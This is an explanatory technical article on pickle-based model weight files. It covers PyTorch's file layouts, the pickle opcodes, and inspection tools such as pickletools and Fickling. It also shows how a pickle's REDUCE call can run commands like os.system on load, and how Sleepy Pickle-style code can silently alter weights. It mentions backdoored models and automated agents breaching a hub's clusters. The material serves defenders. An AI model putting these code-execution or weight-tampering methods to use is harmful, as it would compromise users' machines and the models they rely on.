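# Pickle files of model weights and why shared models are hard to inspect

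## What a shared model file is and why many are pickles

A shared model file holds a trained machine-learning model that other people can download and run. Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of data and computing, so engineers usually start from a model someone else has trained, and either use it as is or train it a little further on their own examples (fine-tuning). They find these models on model hubs, public sites where anyone can upload or download models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted over 1.8 million models in July 2025, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to load such files safely.

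Many of the files on these hubs are pickles, a Python file format. A pickle contains instructions that Python carries out to rebuild the saved model, so opening one means running instructions that a stranger wrote. Even if the file is safe to open, the receiver still knows very little about the model inside.

### Weights, tensors, state dicts and checkpoints

A neural network takes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, as a list of numbers, then multiplies and adds them through several layers to produce an answer. The numbers it multiplies by and the constants it adds are its weights, also called parameters. A training program sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the network examples, measuring how wrong the answers are, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A programmer writes the ordinary code that sets the order of the multiplications and additions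 before training begins.

The toy network in PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a part of the documentation for the Python library in which most people now build neural networks, is small enough to write out whole. It takes four numbers, turns them into two, and turns those into one. It has thirteen weights, rounded here to two decimal places:

| Name | Shape | Values |
|---|---|---|
| l0.weight | 2 × 4 | 0.14, 0.46, −0.03, −0.44; −0.33, 0.28, 0.46, 0.20 |
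| l0.bias | 2 | 0.03, −0.13 |
| l1.weight | 1 × 2 | 0.65, 0.34 |
| l1.bias | 1 | −0.11 |

For the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the first layer multiplies each number by the matching weight in the first row, then adds the products and the first bias: 0.14 + 0.46 − 0.03 − 0.44 + 0.03 = 0.16. The second row gives 0.48 in the same way. Between the layers, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, which changes nothing here. The second layer then computes the network's answer, 0.65 × 0.16 + 0.34 × 0.48 − 0.11, or about 0.16.

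Each row of the table describes one tensor, a grid of numbers with a shape and a number type. PyTorch calls the whole table, which maps each name to its tensor, a state dict. Real state dicts differ from this example mainly in size. The weights of VGG16, an image classifier, are a 528-megabyte download, which at four bytes per number is more than 130 million weights. A state dict can also hold a few numbers other than learned weights, such as the running averages that some layers keep.

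The state dict holds the tensors but not the rule for combining them. For example, the instruction to set negative numbers to zero between the layers is in the network's code, not in the table above. The receiver needs that code to create an empty copy of the network, and then loads the saved values into it.

Programmers also save their work during training, in case the machine fails or they want to continue later, and this requires more than the weights. In the PyTorch tutorial *Saving and Loading Models*, Inkawhich (2018) recommends also saving the state of the optimiser (the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight), the number of passes through the data so far, and the latest training error. The resulting file is often two to three times as large as the model alone. It is usually called a checkpoint, though people use the word loosely for almost any saved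 weights file.

### What pickle was made for

While a program runs, its objects are scattered through the computer's memory and refer to one another by address. These addresses are meaningless once the program ends, so to keep an object, the program has to convert it into a single sequence of bytes from which it can rebuild the object. This conversion is called serialisation, and rebuilding the object is called deserialisation.

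Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects to a file. It was designed in 1995 for what a later Python proposal to extend the format calls "on-disk persistency of arbitrary Python objects". JSON, a text format that programs in many languages use to exchange data, covers numbers, strings, lists and tables, and a person can read it in a text editor. Pickle can also store objects of classes the programmer defined, and the links between objects. But pickle files are not human-readable, and the format works only with Python.

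According to the manual for Python's *pickle* module, a pickle stores functions and classes only by name, along with the name of the module that defines them, and includes none of their code. When Python opens the file, it imports the module and looks up the name. Python works this way so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still load objects saved before the fix. This also gives whoever writes the file some control over what Python imports and calls on the receiver's machine, and Python's developers warn at the top of the manual, "Only unpickle data you trust."

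PyTorch's `torch.save` function uses pickle by default. The line `torch.save(model.state_dict(), "model.pt")` writes the state dict to disk, and changing the first argument lets you save a single tensor, a list of tensors, a full checkpoint or the entire network object instead. PyTorch stores most of the numbers in separate parts of the file and uses pickle for the rest. Nobody has to design a file format or decide in advance what a model may contain. This suited researchers who changed their models from week to week and shared them with colleagues. Pickle's security problem rarely came up as long as the person loading a file had saved it or knew the person who had.

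PyTorch users can save a model in two ways. Saving the whole network object takes the least code, as Inkawhich notes, but pickle keeps only a path to the class, so the file can stop working when someone renames or reorganises the code. PyTorch's developers therefore recommend saving only the state dict, and they now call loading a whole pickled model a "legacy use case". Many people saved the whole object anyway. The software engineer Nelson Elhage, who came to machine learning from outside, described his horror at finding pickle everywhere in the field in *What's with ML software and pickles?* (2023), on the blog Made of Bugs. He objected partly because of security and partly because the files break easily when code and libraries change.

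A pickled model file may hold a plain table of tensors or a large structure of objects whose classes come from half a dozen libraries. Both kinds usually have the extension .pt or .pth, so a recipient cannot tell from the name which one a file is.

### Two questions about one file

Someone who downloads such a file needs to know what it will do to the computer that opens it, and who trained the model, how, and on what data.

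The first question is about the instructions in the pickle. They are all in the file, in a known format with a fixed set of operations, so a careful reader can in principle list them before anything runs. The answer may still depend on code that the file names but does not contain.

The second question is about past events. Training happened on another machine, perhaps a year ago, and the file doesn't have to contain any record of it beyond the weights themselves. Even the weights may not come from training. The thirteen values in the toy network above are random numbers that PyTorch assigned when it created the network, which was never trained. Saved as a state dict, they would make a file that opens without error and has the same names and shapes as a file from the same network after a month of training.

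A file that is safe to load can still contain a model that behaves badly. Suppose someone trains an image classifier to recognise road signs but slips in examples that teach it to read any stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed limit. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only on a trigger its maker chose. The file may contain nothing but ordinary tensors and run no hostile code when loaded, because the harm is in the values. Converting the file to safetensors, a format that stores tensors and no instructions, would not remove the backdoor, because conversion copies the values unchanged.

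An attacker can take a well-made and well-documented model, add a few instructions to its pickle that steal passwords when someone loads the file, and upload the result under a similar name. The original documentation would still describe the weights' training data accurately, but it would not protect users from the attack.

Security researchers make the same distinction. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that examines pickles before anyone loads them. The paper lists risks from earlier work on model supply chains: models trained on poisoned data, models with backdoors, and models that assemble malware while they run. The program covers only attacks that happen during deserialisation, so a clean result is not evidence about how the model was made.

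The questions are connected in one respect. Instructions in a pickle can change the weights while the file loads, so the model in memory can differ from the one in the file. Any inference from the stored weights to the running model is provisional until the receiver knows what the file does when opened, so it makes sense to answer that question first.

### How common pickles still are

The risk is current because hubs still carry pickles. Pickles appear in two counts of popular repositories on Hugging Face (a repository is the folder that holds one model's files), but the figures differ greatly.

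Kellas and colleagues looked at every repository with at least 1,000 downloads a month, at ten points over about two years. In March 2025, the last of these, 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories contained at least one pickle. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 existed only as pickles, as did more than 500 models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. People downloaded from the pickle-only repositories over 400 million times a month, and 1.7 billion times from repositories that offered both a pickle and a safetensors version. The second number counts downloads from a repository, so it does not show how many of those users took the pickle.

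Qin and colleagues also used a threshold of 1,000 monthly downloads, but included only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of 10,023 such repositories, 929 (9.3%) contained pickles. There were 9,544 pickle files, an average of about ten per repository, and the most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The two groups of researchers counted different things, so their figures do not show that pickle's share fell from 45% to 9% in little more than a year. The 2025 sample includes models of every age, including those published before safetensors came out in September 2022 that people still download. The 2026 sample leaves out all of these older models, however popular they are.

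The methods differ too. Kellas and colleagues classified files by extension, counting .bin, .pt and .pth as pickle but not .ckpt. They acknowledge that an extension suggests what a file contains but doesn't prove it. Qin and colleagues used a longer list of thirteen extensions, including .ckpt, to find 10,125 candidates, which they then checked. They accepted a file as a pickle if Hugging Face's own pickle scan had returned a valid result. They examined the other 1,266 themselves, for instance by trying to load PyTorch files inside an isolated container, and found that 580 of these didn't need pickle.

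The checking does not explain most of the gap. If each of those 580 files had been in its own repository with no pickle beside it, and Qin and colleagues had counted them all, their share would have risen to about 15%. Their list of endings includes every one that Kellas and colleagues counted as pickle, so the cruder method could not have given a higher share for the new repositories, and 15% is still only a third of 44.9%. The age of the repositories probably explains most of the difference. So newly published popular models use pickle much less often than older ones, but measuring a rate of decline would require applying one method to repositories of the same age in successive years.

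Someone choosing a recent model from a large laboratory today is fairly unlikely to encounter a pickle. For an established model that other software already depends on, the chance was close to even in 2025.

Old pickles stay for several reasons, the simplest being that nobody deletes them. When a publisher converts a model to safetensors, the original often remains in the repository so that programs that load it by name still work. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, came with a pickled copy beside the safetensors files. Loading such a copy is as dangerous as loading any other pickle.

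Some libraries also save more than tensors. Kellas and colleagues closely examine one example, Flair, a library for processing text. One Flair model, which finds the names of people and places in English sentences, has been downloaded more than a million times. Its file uses Python functions and classes beyond those that a table of tensors requires, so the Flair developers cannot simply switch to a tensor-only format. They would have to rewrite how the library saves and loads its models, and keep supporting the old files.

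Habit also keeps pickles in use. PyTorch remains the main tool for developing models, its users learned to save with `torch.save`, and converting to another format sometimes causes compatibility problems. Even people who have moved to safetensors for the weights can go on publishing pickles without much thought. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions that came with one extra pickled file, which held the fine-tuner's training settings.

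## Reading a weights file without loading it

`pickle.load` and `torch.load` carry out the instructions in a pickle, but other programs only list them. A receiver can use these programs to learn the names, shapes and number types of the tensors, and most of the outside functions that the pickle will import, before anything runs. The receiver first has to work out the file's format and where the pickle sits inside it.

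### Identifying the format

A file's extension does not identify its format. A file ending in .bin, .pt, .pth or .ckpt may be a single pickle, several pickles in a row, a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, or a file with no pickle at all. This is why Qin and colleagues found that 580 of the 1,266 suspected files they checked themselves did not need pickle.

They tested PyTorch files by running `torch.load`, which is a good test because PyTorch applies its own rules for finding the pickle. This also loads the file, so they ran it in a container. For files from NumPy, Python's main library for arrays, they used a loading mode that refuses pickles. For checkpoints from NeMo, an NVIDIA toolkit, they looked inside the TAR archive for the pickled part.

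A receiver can start by checking the file's first bytes, which help identify its format. A ZIP archive normally begins with the letters PK. A pickle in protocol 2 or later (protocols are versions of pickle's instruction set) begins with the byte 0x80, followed by the protocol number. PyTorch files in the older layout described below also begin this way, because they start with a short pickle.

A file's first bytes are good evidence of its format but not proof. Pickles in the two oldest protocols have no header. ZIP programs find an archive's index at its end, so other data can come before the archive, and someone can build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. The security firm Trail of Bits makes Fickling, an open-source tool for examining pickles. Fickling's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, lists the PyTorch formats that people can combine this way.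 The firm's *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) calls it a common misconception that "PyTorch file" means one format, and warns that confusing the formats makes malicious files harder to detect.

### The pickle virtual machine

Python loads a pickle by running its instructions in a small interpreter called the pickle virtual machine. The best description of it is in the comments of Python's `pickletools` module. The machine keeps objects in two places, a stack and a memo. Instructions add objects to the top of the stack and take them from the top. The memo is a numbered list where the machine can keep an object for later use.

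A pickle is a sequence of opcodes, or instructions. The machine runs each opcode once, in file order, until it reaches STOP, and the result is whatever is then on top of the stack. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, so a pickle is easier to read than an ordinary program. According to the comments in Python's pickletools module, the machine also has no function calls, but this is misleading. A pickle cannot define a function, but the REDUCE opcode calls a Python function that the pickle has imported.

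The example below is the pickle of `{'a': 1}`, a Python dictionary (a table of keys and values) with one entry. It uses protocol 2, the default for `torch.save`, and is 17 bytes long.

| Position | Bytes | Opcode | Stack afterwards | Memo afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 02 | PROTO 2 | empty | empty |
| 2 | 7d | EMPTY_DICT | {} | empty |
| 3 | 71 00 | BINPUT 0 | {} | 0: {} |
| 5 | 58 01 00 00 00 61 | BINUNICODE 'a' | {}, 'a' | 0: {} |
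| 11 | 71 01 | BINPUT 1 | {}, 'a' | 0: {}, 1: 'a' |
| 13 | 4b 01 | BININT1 1 | {}, 'a', 1 | 0: {}, 1: 'a' |
| 15 | 73 | SETITEM | {'a': 1} | 0: {'a': 1}, 1: 'a' |
| 16 | 2e | STOP | empty; the machine returns {'a': 1} | no longer needed |

PROTO declares the version and doesn't change the stack. EMPTY_DICT puts an empty dictionary on the stack. BINUNICODE is followed in the file by its data. Four bytes give the length of the text, here 1, and the next byte, 61, is the letter a. BININT1 is also followed by its data, a small whole number. SETITEM has no data of its own. It takes the top two objects, 'a' and 1, off the stack and adds them as key and value to the dictionary underneath. The memo entry refers to the same dictionary, so it changes too.

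The two BINPUT opcodes store objects in the memo that nothing reads again. A function in `pickletools` can remove these unused entries, which would shorten this pickle to 13 bytes. The memo is needed when an object appears twice, as in the list `[a, a]`. The machine has to put the same object in both places, not two equal copies, so it fetches the object from the memo with BINGET.

Python's developers add new opcodes but never change the meaning of existing ones, so a current version of Python can read a pickle from the 1990s. This has led to duplication, and seven of the 68 opcodes are now for writing a whole number.

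### Opcodes that import, invoke and alter

Most opcodes only put a constant on the stack, gather objects into a list or tuple (a fixed sequence of values), or move objects around. Qin and colleagues identify sixteen that matter for security and divide them into three groups.

| Group | Opcode | Takes from the stack | Leaves on the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | GLOBAL | nothing (the names of a module and an object follow in the file) | the function or class with that name |
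| Import | STACK_GLOBAL | a module name and an object name | the function or class with that name |
| Import | EXT1, EXT2, EXT4 | nothing (a number follows in the file) | the function or class registered under that number |
| Invoke | REDUCE | a function or class, and a tuple of arguments | the result of the call |
| Invoke | NEWOBJ, NEWOBJ_EX | a class and a tuple of arguments; NEWOBJ_EX also takes named arguments | a new object of that class |
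| Invoke | INST, OBJ | arguments; OBJ also takes the class, while INST reads its name from the file | a new object of that class |
| Invoke | BUILD | an object and its saved state | the same object with the state restored |
| Alter | APPEND, APPENDS | a list and one or more items | the same list, longer |
| Alter | SETITEM, SETITEMS | a dictionary and one or more pairs | the same dictionary, updated |
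| Alter | ADDITEMS | a set and its new members | the same set, larger |

BUILD is among the opcodes that can call code because a class can define its own method for restoring state. BUILD calls that method if it exists and otherwise copies the saved values into the object.

An attacker can use an import and a call to run a command on the receiver's computer, but harmless files also contain imports and calls, sometimes for trivial reasons. For example, one test in `pickletools` pickles a list that includes the bytes `abc`. The first protocols had no opcode for raw bytes, so the pickle contains the text "abc", an import of `_codecs.encode`, and a REDUCE opcode that calls this function to turn the text into bytes. Protocol 3 added an opcode for bytes, but PyTorch still writes protocol 2. Someone reading a PyTorch pickle can therefore expect imports and calls, and needs to check what they import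 and call.

The alter group is mostly routine too, since every non-empty list or dictionary needs it. An alteration deserves attention when it changes an object the pickle imported rather than built, because the change then affects more than the model.

EXT opcodes are harder to read than GLOBAL because they identify an import by number instead of by name. Python looks up the number in a registry on the receiver's machine. Qin and colleagues note that this registry is normally empty, but an earlier opcode in the same pickle can add an entry to it. The name may therefore be several lines away from the import, in what looks like an ordinary change to a dictionary.

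### Inside a PyTorch file

Since version 1.6.0, `torch.save` has written a ZIP archive by default, without compressing it. PyTorch's documentation gives this layout:

```
checkpoint.pth
├── data.pkl
├── byteorder
├── data/
│   ├── 0
│   ├── 1
│   └── ...
└── version
```

`data.pkl` is the pickle of whatever object the programmer saved, without the numbers in its tensors. Those numbers are in `data/`, which has one file for each storage, the block of raw bytes where PyTorch keeps a tensor's numbers. `byteorder`, added in PyTorch 2.1.0, contains "little" or "big", depending on the order in which the saving machine wrote each number's bytes. `version` contains a format number that the loader can use.

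*TorchScript serialization*, a PyTorch design note on a related format, gives two reasons for storing tensors apart from other data. Tensors regularly exceed pickle's size limits, and separate storage lets programs map the numbers straight from disk into memory. The separation also lets a cautious reader extract a small `data.pkl` from a file of many gigabytes and ignore the rest.

The pickle refers to the storages with persistent IDs, a feature of the format for objects kept outside the pickle. The opcode BINPERSID takes an ID from the stack, passes it to a function that the loading program supplies, and puts the result on the stack. In PyTorch the ID is a tuple of the word "storage", the number type, the name of the file in `data/`, the device the tensor was on, and the number of elements. An older version of the loading code, which a user posted on PyTorch's forum under the title *What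 is the saveid in torch.load source code*, unpacks nearly the same tuple. Python's documentation recommended a plain string for the ID, and according to a developer's comment in an old copy of `torch.save` in Caffe2's *Python API*, PyTorch's tuples work only in the binary protocols.

Several tensors can share one storage. PyTorch's documentation gives the example of a tensor with the numbers 1 to 9 and a second tensor that takes every other number from it, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The archive contains the nine numbers once. The pickle describes the second tensor as four elements that start one place into the storage (the offset) and move two places at a time (the stride).

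Sharing can also put numbers in the file that no saved tensor uses. In another example from the documentation, a programmer makes a tensor of 999 numbers and saves only a slice containing the first five. The file contains all 999, because PyTorch saves the whole storage. If the programmer clones the slice before saving it, the clone has its own storage and the file contains only five. A reader can spot unused numbers by comparing the number of elements in the persistent ID with the number the shape requires.

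The archive may have no `data/` folder, because PyTorch writes tensors from certain devices, such as those it reaches through Google's XLA compiler, as NumPy arrays inside the pickle. PyTorch normally writes a checksum for each part of the archive, but a programmer can turn this off. An ordinary unzip program may then warn or fail on a file that `torch.load` opens without trouble.

### The thirteen weights on disk

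The toy network from the previous section has thirteen weights in four tensors. PyTorch stores each weight in 32 bits, or four bytes, so the weights take up 52 bytes. The documentation saves the state dict as `mymodule.pt`. The parts of the archive are:

| Part | What it contains | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| data.pkl | names, shapes and number types, and the instructions for rebuilding the table | yes, with a disassembler |
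| byteorder | the word "little" on most machines | yes |
| data/0 | l0.weight, 8 numbers, 32 bytes | no |
| data/1 | l0.bias, 2 numbers, 8 bytes | no |
| data/2 | l1.weight, 2 numbers, 8 bytes | no |
| data/3 | l1.bias, 1 number, 4 bytes | no |
| version | a format number | yes |

The pickle first creates an empty OrderedDict, a dictionary that remembers the order of its entries. It then rebuilds the four tensors and adds them under their names. Without the BINPUT lines, the opcodes up to the end of the first tensor are:

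```
PROTO        2
GLOBAL       'collections OrderedDict'
EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
MARK
BINUNICODE   'l0.weight'
GLOBAL       'torch._utils _rebuild_tensor_v2'
MARK
MARK
BINUNICODE   'storage'
GLOBAL       'torch FloatStorage'
BINUNICODE   '0'
BINUNICODE   'cpu'
BININT1      8
TUPLE
BINPERSID
BININT1      0
BININT1      2
BININT1      4
TUPLE2
BININT1      4
BININT1      1
TUPLE2
NEWFALSE
BINGET       0
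EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
TUPLE
REDUCE
```

The first REDUCE calls OrderedDict with no arguments. MARK puts a marker on the stack so that a later opcode can gather everything above it. The five objects from 'storage' to 8 become the persistent ID, which refers to eight 32-bit numbers in `data/0`, saved from the CPU. BINPERSID replaces the ID with the storage itself. The offset (0), shape (2 by 4) and stride (4 and 1) follow. NEWFALSE pushes False, which means PyTorch need not track this tensor for training. The last object is another empty OrderedDict, made from the class stored in the memo. The final REDUCE passes the storage and the objects after it to `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, a PyTorch function that returns the finished tensor.

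The stride shows where each weight is in the storage. The next row down is four places later and the next column across is one place later, so the weight in the second row and third column is six places from the start, in bytes 24 to 27 of `data/0`. The documentation gives its value as 0.4588.

The numbers in `data/0` can't be read without this description. A weight of exactly 0.14 would appear there as the bytes 29 5c 0f 3e. A program that read those four bytes as a 32-bit whole number would get 1,041,194,025, and one that read them as a decimal number in the wrong byte order would get about 0.00000000000005. Nothing in `data/0` indicates which reading is right, or that the eight numbers form two rows of four.

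In this tiny file, the description is longer than the weights. In larger models the weights take up far more space, because the pickle grows with the number of tensors and the storages grow with the number of weights. Making both layers a thousand times wider would greatly increase the number of weights but add only a few bytes to `data.pkl`. In a real model, the part a person can read is a tiny fraction of the file. Its names and shapes often show the type of network and a little about its training.

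The imports also show whether the programmer saved a state dict or the whole network object. The state dict above imports only `OrderedDict`, `FloatStorage` and `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. A pickle of the whole object would also import the class `MyModule` and PyTorch's layer classes.

### Older layouts and TorchScript

PyTorch has used several file layouts, and files in all of them are still around. Trail of Bits lists a TAR archive, from PyTorch 0.1.1, with parts named `sys_info`, `pickle`, `storages` and `tensors`, and a later layout, from 0.1.10, that puts several pickles one after another in a single file. PyTorch used this stacked layout by default until version 1.6.0, and programmers can still choose it.

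PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* gives the order of the parts in a stacked file. The first pickle is a "magic number", a fixed value that marks the file type, which PyTorch still defines as 1950a86a20f9469cfc6c in hexadecimal. The second is a format version, and the third has details of the machine that saved the file. A reader who examines only these will see nothing of the model. The fourth pickle rebuilds the model, and the fifth lists the storages. The raw numbers come after that, with no archive around them.

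TorchScript, a format for running PyTorch models without the original Python program, also uses a ZIP archive and the extension .pt. Besides `data.pkl` and `data/`, a TorchScript archive has a second pickle, `constants.pkl`, and a `code/` folder containing the network's code as readable Python. The archive therefore includes the rule for combining the weights, which a state dict lacks. The TorchScript design note, which dates from PyTorch 1.7, suggests unzipping a model to look inside. Anyone inspecting a model this way should disassemble every pickle in the archive, including the small debugging files next to the code.

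### Tools and what they miss

`pickletools` comes with Python, so it is the simplest place to start. Once the archive is unzipped, `python -m pickletools data.pkl` prints each opcode on its own line with its position and any argument, and `-a` adds a short explanation to each line. Python's *pickletools* manual recommends it for files from untrusted sources because it does not execute the pickle. `pickletools` cannot open the archive itself. The first letter of a ZIP file, P, is also the opcode PERSID, so it starts reading the archive's header as instructions before it fails.

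`pickletools` stops at the first STOP opcode. On a file of stacked pickles, it prints the magic number and ends without an error, so the file looks like it holds one large integer. To reach the model, the reader has to open the file in Python and call `pickletools.dis` on it four times, since each call continues where the last one finished.

`pickletools.dis` is also stricter than Python's unpickler. It raises an error if a pickle stores two objects in the same memo slot or leaves anything on the stack after STOP. The unpickler accepts both, so a file that fails these checks may still load.

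The main drawback is the time it takes the reader. `pickletools` does not print what is on the stack, so the reader has to track which arguments go with which call and look back for the names that STACK_GLOBAL uses. For a large model this can mean thousands of routine steps, but it is feasible for someone who knows the format. Qin and colleagues went through 706 files with `pickletools`, 685 of them pickles without a scan result and 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, and found nothing malicious in any of them.

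Fickling does much of this bookkeeping. It has its own version of the pickle machine, which Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) describes as safe to run on suspect files. It works through the opcodes and writes out equivalent Python code. A pickled list of the numbers 1 to 4 becomes a single line that assigns the list to a variable. The long run of opcodes for `l0.weight` becomes a call to `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with its arguments in order, which a programmer can read easily. Fickling also identifies which PyTorch layout a file uses. Trail of Bits now promotes it mainly as a scanner, as in *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025).

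Because Fickling does not use Python's unpickler, the two can handle the same file differently. Qin and colleagues built two test pickles that change the extension registry and then import through it. Python ran both, but Fickling crashed on them because of a parsing bug. A crash at least shows that something is unusual. Fickling's output is also long for a large model, and Qin and colleagues found that the important lines can be hard to spot among the routine ones.

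Both tools print the module and name of an imported function but don't show what it will do. A reader who doesn't know the function has to look up its code in the version installed on the machine that will load the file.

PyTorch's `torch.serialization.get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint()` disassembles the pickle and lists the name of every global (a function or class that the pickle imports) that is not on PyTorch's allowlist of permitted globals. For the toy network it should return an empty list, because all three of its imports are on the allowlist. The function also leaves out any class the user has already told PyTorch to trust in that session, so two people can get different results for the same file.

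The function also misses types that Python builds while loading. In an example from PyTorch's documentation, a checkpoint contains a NumPy number type and the user approves everything on the function's list. The restricted load can still fail with an error about `numpy.dtype[float32]`, or `numpy.dtypes.Float32DType` in NumPy 1.25 and later. That class does not appear by name in the pickle. Python creates it when it runs the opcodes, so a list made without running them cannot include it. In this case the loader stops and reports the missing type, which delays the user but does not let anything unapproved run.

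FakeTensorMode, another PyTorch feature, looks like the most convenient tool for inspecting a large file, but it still runs the pickle. The user calls `torch.load` inside it and gets back a state dict of "fake" tensors, which have a name, number type, shape, stride and position in the file, but no numbers. The storages take up no memory, so the user can list the contents of a model too large for their computer. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` runs the pickle with restrictions unless the user turns them off. The restrictions reduce the risk but don't remove it.

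Someone who has not decided whether to trust a file can get the same information without loading it. `pickletools` prints the names, types, shapes and strides from `data.pkl`, and the archive's index gives the position of each storage.

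## How loading a pickle can run someone else's code

The toy network's pickle imports and calls `OrderedDict` and `_rebuild_tensor_v2`. Python makes these calls while it loads the file, and would make any other call in the file the same way. Whoever writes a pickle therefore chooses what code runs on the computer that loads it.

### From `__reduce__` to REDUCE

Python cannot save some objects just by copying their values. The manual for Python's pickle module gives the example of a class that reads a text file line by line. An object of this class holds an open file, which exists only while the program runs, so Python saves the file's name and the number of lines read so far. To rebuild the object, Python has to run code in one of the class's methods, which opens the file again and reads forward to the same line.

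A class can control how Python saves and rebuilds its objects by defining a method named `__reduce__`. When Python saves an object, it calls this method, which usually returns a function (or a class) and a tuple of arguments. Python writes the function's name and the arguments into the pickle, followed by the opcode REDUCE. When someone loads the pickle, REDUCE calls the function with those arguments, and the result becomes the rebuilt object. `__reduce__` can return up to four more items, such as saved state or the members of a list, which Python restores after the call, mostly with opcodes like BUILD and APPENDS.

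The short program below uses `__reduce__` to save a call to `print`, the Python function that displays text:

```python
import pickle

class Greeting:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return (print, ("hello",))

data = pickle.dumps(Greeting(), protocol=2)
pickle.loads(data)
```

`pickle.dumps` calls `__reduce__` and gets back the function `print` and the word "hello". It does not call `print`, so nothing appears on the screen yet. The resulting pickle is 42 bytes long. `pickle.loads` then runs it, and without the BINPUT opcodes the steps are:

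| Opcode | What happens on the receiver's machine | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Python reads the protocol number | empty |
| GLOBAL '__builtin__ print' | Python imports the function `print` | print |
| BINUNICODE 'hello' | the text goes on the stack | print, 'hello' |
| TUPLE1 | Python wraps the text in a tuple of one | print, ('hello',) |
| REDUCE | Python calls `print('hello')`, and the word appears on the screen | None |
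| STOP | the load ends and returns None | empty |

Protocol 2 uses the module's Python 2 name, `__builtin__`, which Python 3 translates to `builtins`. The load returns None, Python's empty value, because that is what `print` returns.

The class `Greeting` does not appear in the pickle, so the receiver doesn't need a copy of it. Its `__reduce__` method ran on the sender's computer when the sender saved the object, and only the call to `print` runs on the receiver's computer.

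The sender doesn't need a class, because anyone who knows the opcodes can write the bytes by hand. Python's manual includes a handwritten pickle that imports `os.system`, a function that passes a command to the operating system, and uses it to display "hello world". The article *Security of Python's pickle and marshal modules* analyzes a similar pickle, six opcodes long, that lists the folders at the top of the disk.

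REDUCE makes its call as soon as the machine reaches it, whatever comes later in the file. ReversingLabs, a software security company, tested this with a harmless pickle that wrote a line of text to a new file. The researchers damaged the pickle just before its end. Loading it produced an error but still created the text file. So a model file that fails to load may already have run its code.

### The same opcode rebuilds tensors

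The machine handles a call that rebuilds a tensor exactly as it handles a call that runs a command:

| Purpose | Function the pickle imports | Arguments | Result of REDUCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild l0.weight | `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2` | the storage, offset, shape and stride, and two settings | a 2 × 4 tensor |
| Display a word | `print` | 'hello' | None |
| Run a command | `os.system` | the text of the command | a number showing whether the command succeeded |

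A pickle can name any importable function, whether or not it is suitable for rebuilding data, and by default Python imports it.

Refusing every file that contains REDUCE would block harmless models too. The toy network's state dict uses REDUCE at least nine times, once for the table and twice for each of the four tensors. Kellas and colleagues illustrate the legitimate use with a made-up library whose `Tensor` class has a `__reduce__` method. The method returns the name of a weights file and a function that reads it. Loading a model calls this function, as the library's author intended. If Python's developers removed REDUCE, ordinary PyTorch state dicts would stop loading, but files could still run code through NEWOBJ and BUILD.

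Python's developers have kept the feature but warn people about it. The documentation for Python 3.1.4, released in June 2011, describes the module as "not intended to be secure against erroneous or maliciously constructed data", and the current manual says "The pickle module is not secure." Kellas and colleagues also date public discussion of the danger to 2011, several years before PyTorch existed, so the people who chose pickle for sharing models could have known about the problem.

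### What an attacker gains

Code in a pickle runs with the same rights as the program that loads the file. For example, Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular library of image models. A malicious checkpoint could run code "in the context of the current process", meaning as part of the program that opened it. The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.0.26.

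If a researcher loads such a file on a laptop, the code can usually read whatever the researcher can read, including private documents, saved passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. It can send them elsewhere if the laptop is online. On a company's server, it may have access to training data, customers' requests or credentials for cloud storage.

One compromised machine can give an attacker access to many others. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 2026) describes how a swarm of automated agents ran code on one of the company's data-processing machines, gained wider control of it, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The attack began with a malicious dataset, not a pickle, but code from a pickle loaded on the same machine would have started with the same access.

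Hubs also load files that strangers upload. In a demonstration, the security company HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch file to attack a Hugging Face service that converts models to safetensors. According to The Aerospace Corporation's *New Hugging Face Vulnerability Exposes AI Models to Supply Chain Attacks*, this could have let an attacker take over models that users submitted for conversion and propose changes to any repository on the site.

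The attacker still has to get someone to load the file. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024) describe how this can happen on Hugging Face. They assume that users generally trust well-known hubs and popular contributors, and often care more about convenience than security checks. Anyone can create an account and upload a model. An attacker who wants a trusted name can use a leaked access token to publish from a reputable account, or register a name that a respected organisation has abandoned. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes routes that do not depend on a hub, such as replacing a file during download, phishing, or getting help from an insider.

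The attacker usually doesn't know what kind of computer will load the file, which Trail of Bits considers a real obstacle. A sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs), an account with limited permissions, or a firewall that blocks outgoing connections can prevent the code from doing serious damage. These defences work less well if the code changes the model itself, because the program running the model normally passes the model's answers to users.

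### Changing the model during loading

While a pickle loads, its code can access the model in the program's memory. In attacks that Trail of Bits named Sleepy Pickle, the code uses this access to alter some of the weights or replace the functions that run the model.

In the toy network, for instance, code in the pickle could change the last bias from −0.11 to 0.89 after Python had read that number from the file. For the input 1, 1, 1, 1, the answer would rise from about 0.16 to about 1.16, although the four bytes in `data/3` would still stand for −0.11. The code could instead change the function that runs the network, and then the answers could be wrong even with all thirteen weights correct in memory.

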